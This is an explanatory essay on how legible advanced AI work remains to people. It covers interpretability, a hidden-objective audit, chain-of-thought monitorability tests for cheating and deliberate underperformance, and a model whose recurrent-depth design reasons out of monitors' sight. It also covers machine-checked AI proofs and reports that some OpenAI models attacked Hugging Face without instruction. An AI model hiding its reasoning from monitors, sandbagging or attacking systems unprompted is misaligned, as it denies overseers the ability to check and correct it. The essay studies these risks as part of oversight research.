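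Some explanations worked on the model without making sense to people. Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms *machine-only synonyms*. They also trained a word on deliberately incorrect answers, but Gemma described it as producing incomplete or meaningless ones.

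This is a problem for anyone hoping to learn from a model through such explanations. Replacing a word with an explanation tests whether the model responds to the explanation. "Lack" does fairly well on that test, but a human reader learns almost nothing from it. People also already knew the seven concepts. Nobody in these experiments tried to learn an unfamiliar concept from a new word, so the experiments provide much less evidence about teaching than the chess puzzles do.

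### Reading the inside of language models

AlphaZero plays board games, whereas language models deal with almost any subject. Researchers studying language models try to identify *features*, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. A *circuit* is a group of connected features that together carry out part of a computation.

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and others. They replaced parts of a model with a substitute made of features that are easier to interpret, then traced which features influenced which others on a single prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found that when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas helped activate features for Austin.

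To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached its answer, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. Circuit tracing can therefore expose plausible explanations that don't match how the model reached its answer.

However, the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A person needed a few hours to understand the circuits, even for a prompt a few dozen words long. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours and yield about 250 useful accounts, which would still omit anything the substitute model failed to capture. Models now write thousands of words of reasoning on a single problem, so people could analyze only a tiny sample of their work by hand.

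Larger models take more computing to explain. In 2024, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and estimated that finding all of the model's features with the same technique would take far more computing than training the model had. That computing counts towards E, the cost of producing an explanation, which doesn't include the time people spend reading it.

### Using AI systems as interpreters

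If human time is the main obstacle, AI systems could do the interpreting. In 2023, Steven Bills and others at OpenAI tried this in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what each neuron in the much older GPT-2 responded to, based on text that activated the neuron. A model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the explanation's score measured how close the predictions were. Just over 1,000 of about 307,000 neurons received an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

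Bills and colleagues also varied the strength of both the explainer and the model under study. Stronger explainers wrote better explanations, as the keeping-pace view predicts, but explanations got worse as the model under study got larger, as the rising-cost view predicts. Whether the cost rises depends on which effect is stronger when both models improve together, and experiments with models from 2023 cannot settle that for current ones. Single neurons are also a poor unit to explain because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers moved to features.

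Later systems investigate whole models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four human teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. Anthropic then gave a similar task to an AI agent that could question the model and inspect its features. The agent found the objective in 13% of single investigations, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Such agents save people a lot of work, but whoever reads an agent's report is again reading an AI-written explanation and needs some way to check it.

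### A narrower goal for interpretability

Some interpretability researchers now doubt that anyone will fully reverse-engineer a large model. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that features from a popular extraction method were worse at detecting harmful requests than a *linear probe*, a much simpler tool that researchers train directly on labelled examples. The team reduced its work on the extraction method. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and others on the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends starting from a concrete safety problem, trying the simplest method first, and measuring progress on tasks with a clear result.

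This change of direction reflects a judgement about where a limited number of researchers can make progress soonest. It is evidence against assuming that a complete, readable account of each new model will arrive in time, but it does not prove that ambitious interpretability will fail, and other groups continue to trace circuits. A probe can serve as a check by flagging requests that look harmful, but it reveals much less than such an account would because it does not show how the model reasons about those requests.

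In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the more optimistic goal of having interpretability reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Insight into a quarter of short prompts fell well short of that, as did an AI investigator that found a planted objective in fewer than half of its attempts. Detection may advance faster than those figures suggest, because a detector can work without anyone understanding the whole model. For the same reason, Anthropic could meet Amodei's goal and still have models whose discoveries nobody can follow.

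## Measurements of the written reasoning of released models

Reading a model's chain of thought takes much less work than tracing its circuits, because the model writes it mostly in ordinary language. Investigators already depend on it. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. In an interview for *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

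Chain-of-thought tests also provide the closest thing to a continuing series of legibility measurements for the most capable systems. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) announced that OpenAI would test how well monitors can use each new reasoning model's chain of thought and publish the results in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The paper also added results for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the series covers several generations of models.

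In this series, though, AI monitors read the reasoning. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the tests, because developers of closed models usually release only summaries of the reasoning, so Roytburg and colleagues studied only open models.

### What monitorability measures

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. It overlaps with legibility but differs from it, since a monitor may correctly predict that a model copied a leaked answer without being able to follow the mathematics around it.

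Guan and colleagues distinguish two ways a chain of thought can be inadequate for monitoring. The relevant information may be missing, which is a failure of faithfulness, or it may be present in a form the monitor can't understand, which is a failure of legibility. An omission is harmless if the monitor can fill in the missing step, as when a model doing long multiplication leaves out 2 × 2 = 4. But omissions become harder to justify as the capability gap between model and monitor widens, because a step that is trivial for the model may no longer be trivial for the monitor.

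OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of three kinds:

- *Intervention tests* change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed.
- *Process tests* use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance, and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
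- *Outcome-property tests* check whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

In its simplest form, the score is

score = (share of true cases flagged) × (share of false cases cleared)

A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears none of the honest work.

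Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure, in which a language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The rater gave high scores to several leading models' reasoning on difficult tests. This measure is closer to legibility as people experience it, but the rater was a capable model, which may follow reasoning that a person could not.

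### Longer reasoning and the monitorability tax

OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable in late 2025. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and reading the reasoning worked much better than looking only at actions and answers. Exceptions included a test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user, where monitorability was very low.

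Two further results support the keeping-pace view. First, monitors did better when they were stronger or reasoned for longer, and the extra effort helped more when they could see the chain of thought. Second, monitors did better when researchers asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint. Most of that benefit came from the new reasoning the model wrote before replying, rather than from the replies.

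The most direct evidence on the cost of legibility comes from OpenAI, which trained models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100 and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the disadvantage of choosing the smaller model the *monitorability tax*, which includes both the extra compute needed to reach the same capability and the small loss of capability compared with spending that compute on the larger model.

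The computation a model needs to produce an answer is roughly proportional to its parameter count times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes. The table uses invented numbers for two models that are equally good at a task.

| | Large model, short reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| Tokens written per answer | 2,000 | 40,000 |
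| Relative computing | 200 | 400 |
| Time for a person to read it | 6 minutes | 2 hours |

The small model needs twice the computing, a tax of 100% by Leike's measure, but the burden on a human reader is 20 times larger. Longer reasoning is therefore a good way to help machines monitor a model, but it makes the work more legible to people only if something helps them find the passages that matter.

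OpenAI trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the comparison. OpenAI also measured capability only on mathematics, science and programming, the subjects it had trained the models on.

### Reasoning that weaker models can use

Roytburg and colleagues instead tested whether a weak model could finish a stronger model's work. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave two much smaller models increasingly long opening portions of each chain and recorded whether each small model reached the right answer. A chain's usefulness is the small models' average accuracy over all the portions. For example, a chain scores about 0.7 for a small model that succeeds once it has seen 30% of the reasoning,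 and about 0.1 for one that needs 90%.

The weak negative correlation between accuracy and usefulness (−0.39) appears to support the rising-cost view. But the ranking of individual models is much less tidy:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for accuracy | Rank for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
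| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking is among the most accurate models and has the most useful reasoning. Comparing only the overall ranks of the 12 models gives a correlation of −0.17, but this becomes +0.27 without the two GPT-OSS models, which come from the same developer. The negative correlation is therefore better evidence about that family of models than about capability in general.

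Length explains part of the pattern, since longer chains tended to be more useful (a correlation of 0.68). This fits OpenAI's finding that longer chains are easier to monitor. Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average and OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716. Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning helped small models most, but it ranked only eleventh for avoiding repetition, so a person might find it tedious.

Usefulness also predicted how well a weak monitor could judge whether mathematical reasoning was correct. When the errors were the models' own, monitors scored 0.80 out of 1 on Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. For graduate science, usefulness did not predict the monitors' performance once the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that the monitors lacked the necessary facts, which clear reasoning could not supply.

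The intelligibility of a model's reasoning is separate from its usefulness to a weak model. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) used an AI judge to look for meaningless text. Such text doesn't necessarily make an answer wrong, so a developer who scores only the final answer has little reason to remove it.

### Why recurrent depth leaves less text

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days before, the news site The Information had reported that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, a design that lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down.

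Most language models are Transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. To produce each token, the model passes information up through the layers once. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than there are layers, the model has to write an intermediate result, which it reads when it starts the next pass. The chain of thought is therefore partly a necessity. If a problem needs S steps in a row and the network is d layers deep, the model must write roughly

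S / d

tokens at the least. A problem with 12,000 sequential steps needs about 100 tokens from a network with 120 layers.

With recurrent depth, some layers process the same information several times before the model writes a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives an example with four layers, in which the model goes through the second and third layers three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

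The network has four layers but an effective depth of eight. A list of thousands of numbers, sometimes called *neuralese*, passes around the loop, and nobody can read it as text.

Looping gets more processing from the same parameters, so a smaller network can do the work of a larger one. Studies that Kahn describes found that looped models could match ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing. The extra passes still take computing, so on a fixed budget, a model that does twice as much work per token can write only half as many tokens. Doubling the depth in the earlier example also cuts the minimum from 100 tokens to 50. Real models write far more than the minimum, however, so a deeper model could keep writing just as much if its developer trained it to and paid for the extra computing.

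Astral Codex Ten also explains why developers don't yet let models loop indefinitely. Models learn to reason partly from human writing, which contains many examples of people thinking in words but none of people thinking in lists of numbers.

### How far Astra's design matters

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the first report, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

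Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* treats this as answering the worst fears, but regards the design as a step towards systems that do more of their reasoning out of sight.

Pachocki's argument is strong if the comparison with GPT-4 is right. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and the critics did not object to that doubling. A loop that adds 100 layers' worth of processing hides no more reasoning than 100 extra layers would. More extreme designs could carry unreadable information from one token to the next through a whole document. With 120 layers and 100,000 tokens, such a model could perform 12 million consecutive steps without writing any of them down, which makes a factor of two small by comparison.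 But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't check Pachocki's comparison.

Several critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other developers might go further even if OpenAI does not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Such a standard would need a measure to limit, and Redwood Research proposes one in *an operationalization of opaque serial depth*. It counts the steps a system can take between points where its information is rooted in natural language. Ordinary models score far below the extreme designs on this measure, even after heavy scaling.

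Pachocki, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo agree on more than their exchange suggests. All three co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper in which they asked researchers to investigate how unusual architectures affect monitoring. They also asked developers to report on monitorability, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Pachocki still expects monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on changes to the architecture.

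Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been raising concerns about keeping its models legible, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information and that their concerns played no part. The researchers dispute this. The episode shows that some of the people closest to the models were worried, but it provides no new measurement. Pachocki has said that OpenAI will share more about Astra's architecture.

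### Capability or design?

Monitorability could decline as models become more capable. A stronger model can work out internally what a weaker one has to write down, and it can skip steps that its reader needs. Monitorability could also decline because developers choose cheaper designs, such as recurrent depth, penalties for long reasoning, or Prefix Sliding, which saves computing by discarding many of the intermediate reasoning tokens. Developers may even welcome some loss of legibility, because rivals can use readable reasoning to train cheaper models.

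OpenAI's comparison of large and small models is the best evidence for separating these causes. It held capability equal, so capability can't explain why the larger models were harder to monitor. The difference came from using a bigger network instead of more thinking time to reach the same capability. Capability may still have an effect of its own.

The decline in monitorability from Sol to Astra can't show which change contributed most, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Astra is more capable and has a different architecture, and OpenAI also changed its training data and how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. If monitorability fell by 10 points, to use an invented number, the increase in capability might account for all of the decline or none of it. It might even have raised monitorability by 5 points while the new architecture lowered it by 15.

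Measuring more released models would help distinguish the effect of capability from that of design only if the two varied separately. If each generation is both stronger and deeper than the last, ten generations are no better than two for telling the effects apart. The earlier models help little because they show no clear decline in monitorability. OpenAI found no meaningful loss of monitorability over two large reinforcement learning runs, and *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the GPT 5.5 system card, describes the model's monitorability as mostly similar to that of past models.

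The tests can also produce a false trend. In one test of whether models deliberately underperform, monitorability seemed to drop late in training. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped underperforming, so the score reflected random variation in its answers. Their original method kept any problem where the intervention seemed to have an effect, and chance alone produces an apparent effect in about half the problems with no real effect. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to measure monitorability. With this correction, too few valid problems remained late in training to report a score.

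On a fixed test, monitorability can also fall because the model has improved. A problem that once took pages of reasoning may take only a few lines, even if the model still has to write out its reasoning on harder problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* therefore separates a model's *propensity* to write out its reasoning, which training can change, from the *necessity* of doing so, which depends on the difficulty of the task and the depth of the network.

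In a fair test, researchers would train looped and ordinary models on the same data at several sizes, repeating the training several times at each size. They would then compare equally capable pairs on problems near the limit of the models' ability, using the same monitors and some human readers. Only a developer with a large budget could do this near the frontier, and it would have to pay for many models it did not intend to sell.

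The answer matters because developers can reverse a design choice. If the savings that Kahn describes held for a model like Astra, giving up recurrent depth would require 2 to 10 times as much computing for the same performance. That would be a large disadvantage in a competitive market, but its size is known, and a standard that applied to every developer would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by keeping recurrent depth. If capability is the main cause, however, a developer could give up recurrent depth and still have a model whose reasoning is too sparse to follow.

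## Case reports from mathematics: proofs that software can check and people cannot read

If a model's reasoning becomes too sparse to follow, people may still be able to check what the model produces. This is easiest in mathematics, where software can check a proof without anyone understanding it. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies announced proofs of several of the field's most famous open problems, and mathematicians were confident in results they could not explain.

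### How Lean checks a proof

A file in Lean contains a formal statement of a theorem and a proof of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a simple theorem as an example: if x is at least −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative. In Lean it could look like this:

```
theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factor : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
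  have second : 0 ≤ x + 1 := by linarith
  rw [factor]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) second
```

Everything before the first `:= by` is the statement. The rest is the proof, which rewrites the expression as (x − 1)² × (x + 1) and shows that neither factor can be negative. The words `ring` and `linarith` call small programs that fill in routine algebra. Lean expands all of this into elementary steps, and a short program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If someone wrongly wrote the factors as (x − 1) × (x + 1)², `ring` would fail and Lean would reject the file.

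People therefore have to trust the kernel, but not whoever wrote the proof or the programs that filled in the algebra. They also have to check that the statement is the theorem they care about, and that the proof doesn't rely on extra axioms or on `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished step.

Kernels are short enough for a person to read. The core of one independent version has just over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports, according to the blog post *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

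This arrangement leaves people little to check, however long the proof gets. A longer proof takes a computer more time to check, but it leaves the kernel unchanged and need not make the statement any longer. It also doesn't matter how much more capable the author is than the reader.

### Earlier proofs that relied on computers

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without neighbouring countries matching. Their proof needed a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges, also depended on extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the referees were only 99% certain it was correct. Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in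 2005, and Hales and a large team did the same for the Kepler conjecture in 2014.

Like a large simulation, both proofs include calculations that people cannot follow in full. But people devised the overall arguments and could explain what the calculations were for.

The mathematician Floris van Doorn says in *Beweisprüfer und KI*, an article in the German magazine Spektrum, that formalising a one-page textbook proof by hand takes days or weeks, even when Lean already contains all the concepts. In 2020, Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a proof of his because nobody else knew the area well enough. They confirmed it after half a year, and Scholze said the exercise had taught him what made his own argument work. People who formalise a proof by hand have to understand it. AI systems now do this work for them, so they no longer gain that understanding.

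### The autumn of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can break down, with a tiny part of the fluid reaching infinite speed. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model formalised it in Lean in 17 more, at a rate of nearly ten manuscript pages an hour.

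Two weeks later, mathematicians had learned little from the 166-page manuscript. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that it doesn't indicate which parts are important and which are routine. Few of his colleagues thought the result was wrong.

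The write-ups, which haste made worse, are a more likely cause of this difficulty than concepts alien to humans. Two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed the general strategy, which combines an infinite cascade of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on related problems with AI, and had a Lean-verified proof about the simpler Euler equations by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read". They wanted to write a more elegant version but published early after word of their progress reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologised for one of the resulting papers, calling it "AI slop". According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem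 before they write up an explanation of it. Easy checking can therefore reduce the incentive to write legible proofs, because an author no longer has to explain a proof to convince people that it is correct.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. A specialist who took a month to master each manuscript would need about 60 years to get through them all.

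Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes three more results that OpenAI announced on 26 October. The first was a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the AI's output for both. The third was a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a mathematically sound theory. OpenAI withheld that proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

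The largest proof came from Anthropic. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional proof. At ten seconds a line, reading the code would take about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years of full-time work.

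Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he had not mastered. He warned that his summary of those steps "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times (2026). He also admitted that the code was "full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof.

### Who has confirmed what

The Riemann proof has the strongest outside confirmation. A day after its release, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They checked an exported copy of the proof in case the original files contained malicious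 code. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

The formal statement is unusually trustworthy because people wrote it before there was a proof to fit it to. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The joint certification contradicts Hindustan Times' report that nobody outside the team had checked the statement. The certification covers only the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge also claims a more general version.

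| Result | Released | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | 166-page manuscript and Lean proof | Mathematicians widely accept the Lean result, but it doesn't verify the manuscript |
| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | The AI's output | Experts were still working through it in late October |
| Yang–Mills existence (OpenAI) | Nothing | None, and OpenAI's own committee wanted to be convinced first |
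| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean | Lean and Mathlib organisations, and Rubinstein |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November) | 79-page paper and Lean code | None reported in late November, and a numerical certificate that the proof needs was still missing |

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, has not decided whether to pay Alpöge. Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a Lean check is not enough.

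### A verified proof beside an unverified one

OpenAI described its Lean code for Navier–Stokes as a formalisation of the results in its manuscript. Bastounis and colleagues compared the code with the manuscript and found that they contain different arguments. They argue that the Lean proof therefore cannot show that the manuscript is right, though they do not claim that it is wrong.

One mismatch concerns a lemma about a function F that repeats in two directions, like wallpaper. The proof splits F into waves, each with a frequency k, and has to show that a sum over all the waves is finite. In two dimensions, this works if the terms shrink faster than 1/|k|². If the proof assumes control of m + 4 derivatives of F, the waves shrink like 1/|k|^(m+4). Bounding m derivatives of the result uses up m of those powers, and a division in the lemma uses up one more. That leaves

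(m + 4) − m − 1 = 3

which is enough. The Lean proof assumes control of m + 5 derivatives and ends up with 4. That works too, but the Lean result is weaker because it demands more of F.

The second, more fundamental mismatch is in the bound used to show that two solutions must be identical. The manuscript's bound depends on the size of the difference between them. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and it comes from a different argument.

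Such mismatches are easy to produce. An AI system starts with a formal statement and a written proof, then revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Nothing tests whether the code follows the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this by giving GPT-6 Astra the faulty factorisation of x³ − x² − x + 1 and asking it to write the argument in Lean. Astra returned a valid proof with the correct factors.

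OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If he is right, the theorem is proved, but mathematicians who spend weeks on the manuscript still have to look for errors themselves. Translating the Lean proof into English would not automatically spare them this work, because somebody would have to check the translation too.

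AI did help with the comparison. When Bastounis and colleagues told Astra which lemma or bound worried them, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. They still had to check its findings by hand, which they call "delicate and highly time consuming".

### What the theorem about translation covers

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translating mathematics into formal language. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if such an n exists.

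The equation x₁ + x₂ = n has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n without one, and r is undefined. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation would therefore set n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean would accept the proof, even though a faithful translator should have refused.

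The theorem covers all such equations with at least nine unknowns besides n. No algorithm can decide in every case whether the required n exists, even with access to a device that can always determine whether a given program will eventually stop. More complicated definitions make the problem harder without limit. This is the basis for the paper's claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

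The claim applies only to a translator that must give the right verdict on every possible text. It doesn't show that any particular proof is difficult to translate. A translator could ask the author whether n exists, or decline to translate the passage. The limit is also the same for weak and strong AI systems, so it gives no reason to expect translation to take more work as AI becomes more capable.

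Practical failures are better evidence of the current danger. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and it relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. For one of the books, Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, examined that book and concluded that none of those formalisations was accurate. Lean users caught these errors quickly because they knew the material. They would have much more trouble checking Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines.

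### Proof digestion

Tao divides progress on a mathematical problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, communicating it clearly, having other mathematicians absorb it, accept it and start using it in their own work (digestion), and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages, so Tao expects proofs to pile up, but he doesn't estimate how long digestion takes.

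The backlog of proofs that people have yet to understand can keep growing even if they learn to understand proofs faster. Suppose a field receives 100 verified proofs a month and its members can understand 10, so the backlog grows by 90 a month. If AI assistance triples their speed, each proof takes a third of the time to understand, but the backlog still grows by 70 a month.

For large numbers of proofs to remain legible, AI has to speed up reading about as much as it speeds up writing. It has done this poorly so far. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) reports that Tao has observed that AI agents rarely find the reorganisations that would make their long proofs readable. Authors also have less reason to make their proofs readable. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) predicts that mathematicians will hand tedious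 calculations to software, where they used to arrange them carefully so that people could verify them.

People and AI systems can simplify a Lean proof without the risk of breaking it unnoticed, because Lean can check the proof each time they delete or replace a section. If Alpöge is right that most of his argument is unnecessary, AI agents could remove much of it this way. But Lean cannot measure how clear a proof is, and the shortest version may not be the easiest to understand.

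Mathematicians disagree about whether anyone should publish a proof before understanding it. Tao says authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He thinks rewarding people for being first draws effort away from understanding proofs. Brian Conrad of Stanford called Alpöge's release "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended it, arguing that releasing the proof lets everyone start working to understand it. He compared the proof to a volume in a library that holds every possible book, and said Alpöge had found it and taken it off the shelf without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense.

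### AI proofs that people did digest

The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs suggest that proofs are still easy to check but have become hard to understand. Two other AI results from 2026 make that conclusion less clear.

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, and an OpenAI model disproved this. The model's proof was valid, but researchers at OpenAI and many other mathematicians significantly improved it, according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). People therefore understood the AI's work well enough to improve it.

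The second result is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials whose Jacobian, a measure of how much the map stretches space at each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. It says that another polynomial map can always undo such a map. A short calculation confirms the counterexample, but nobody could see at first why it worked. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have

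3 × 120 = 360

adjustable coefficients. Their Jacobian can have 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant one have to vanish. The 360 numbers therefore have to satisfy 1,329 equations at once, which looks like a miracle.

Tao explained most of the example by rebuilding it from products of simple polynomials. He used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations. One step still lacked a fully satisfactory geometric explanation, according to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026). Tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week, many of them written with AI help. This suggests that people could use the result, though it doesn't prove that they understood it.

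These cases rule out the strong claim that AI proofs of important results are beyond human understanding. They also suggest that AI can help people digest such proofs, but how much it helps is unknown. Nobody has timed comparable mathematicians digesting the same proof with and without AI, and Tao might have done nearly as well without it.

The two digested results may also have been much easier to absorb. In the unit distance paper, W. T. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. By this measure, a proof of 17 million lines that could be reconstructed from a few pages of hints could be easier than a ten-page proof in which every line needed a new idea. Nobody has estimated this measure for the Riemann proof, so its length alone doesn't show how hard it will be to understand.

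Some evidence suggests that the problem gets worse as the work gets harder. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* compared AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* and found that they were more likely to diverge where the proofs were more complex. However, it measured differences in structure rather than reading time, and the propositions are more than 2,000 years old.

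The famous cases are a biased sample. Tao points out that companies announce successes and seldom publish failures, and newspapers cover celebrated problems, which tend to have long proofs. An AI proof that a specialist can understand in an afternoon rarely makes the news. Neither do most of the dozens of AI submissions to a database of Erdős's problems, many of which no expert has yet vouched for. The famous cases also come from mathematics, where Lean can certify a result that nobody understands, a safeguard that a similar discovery in medicine would lack.

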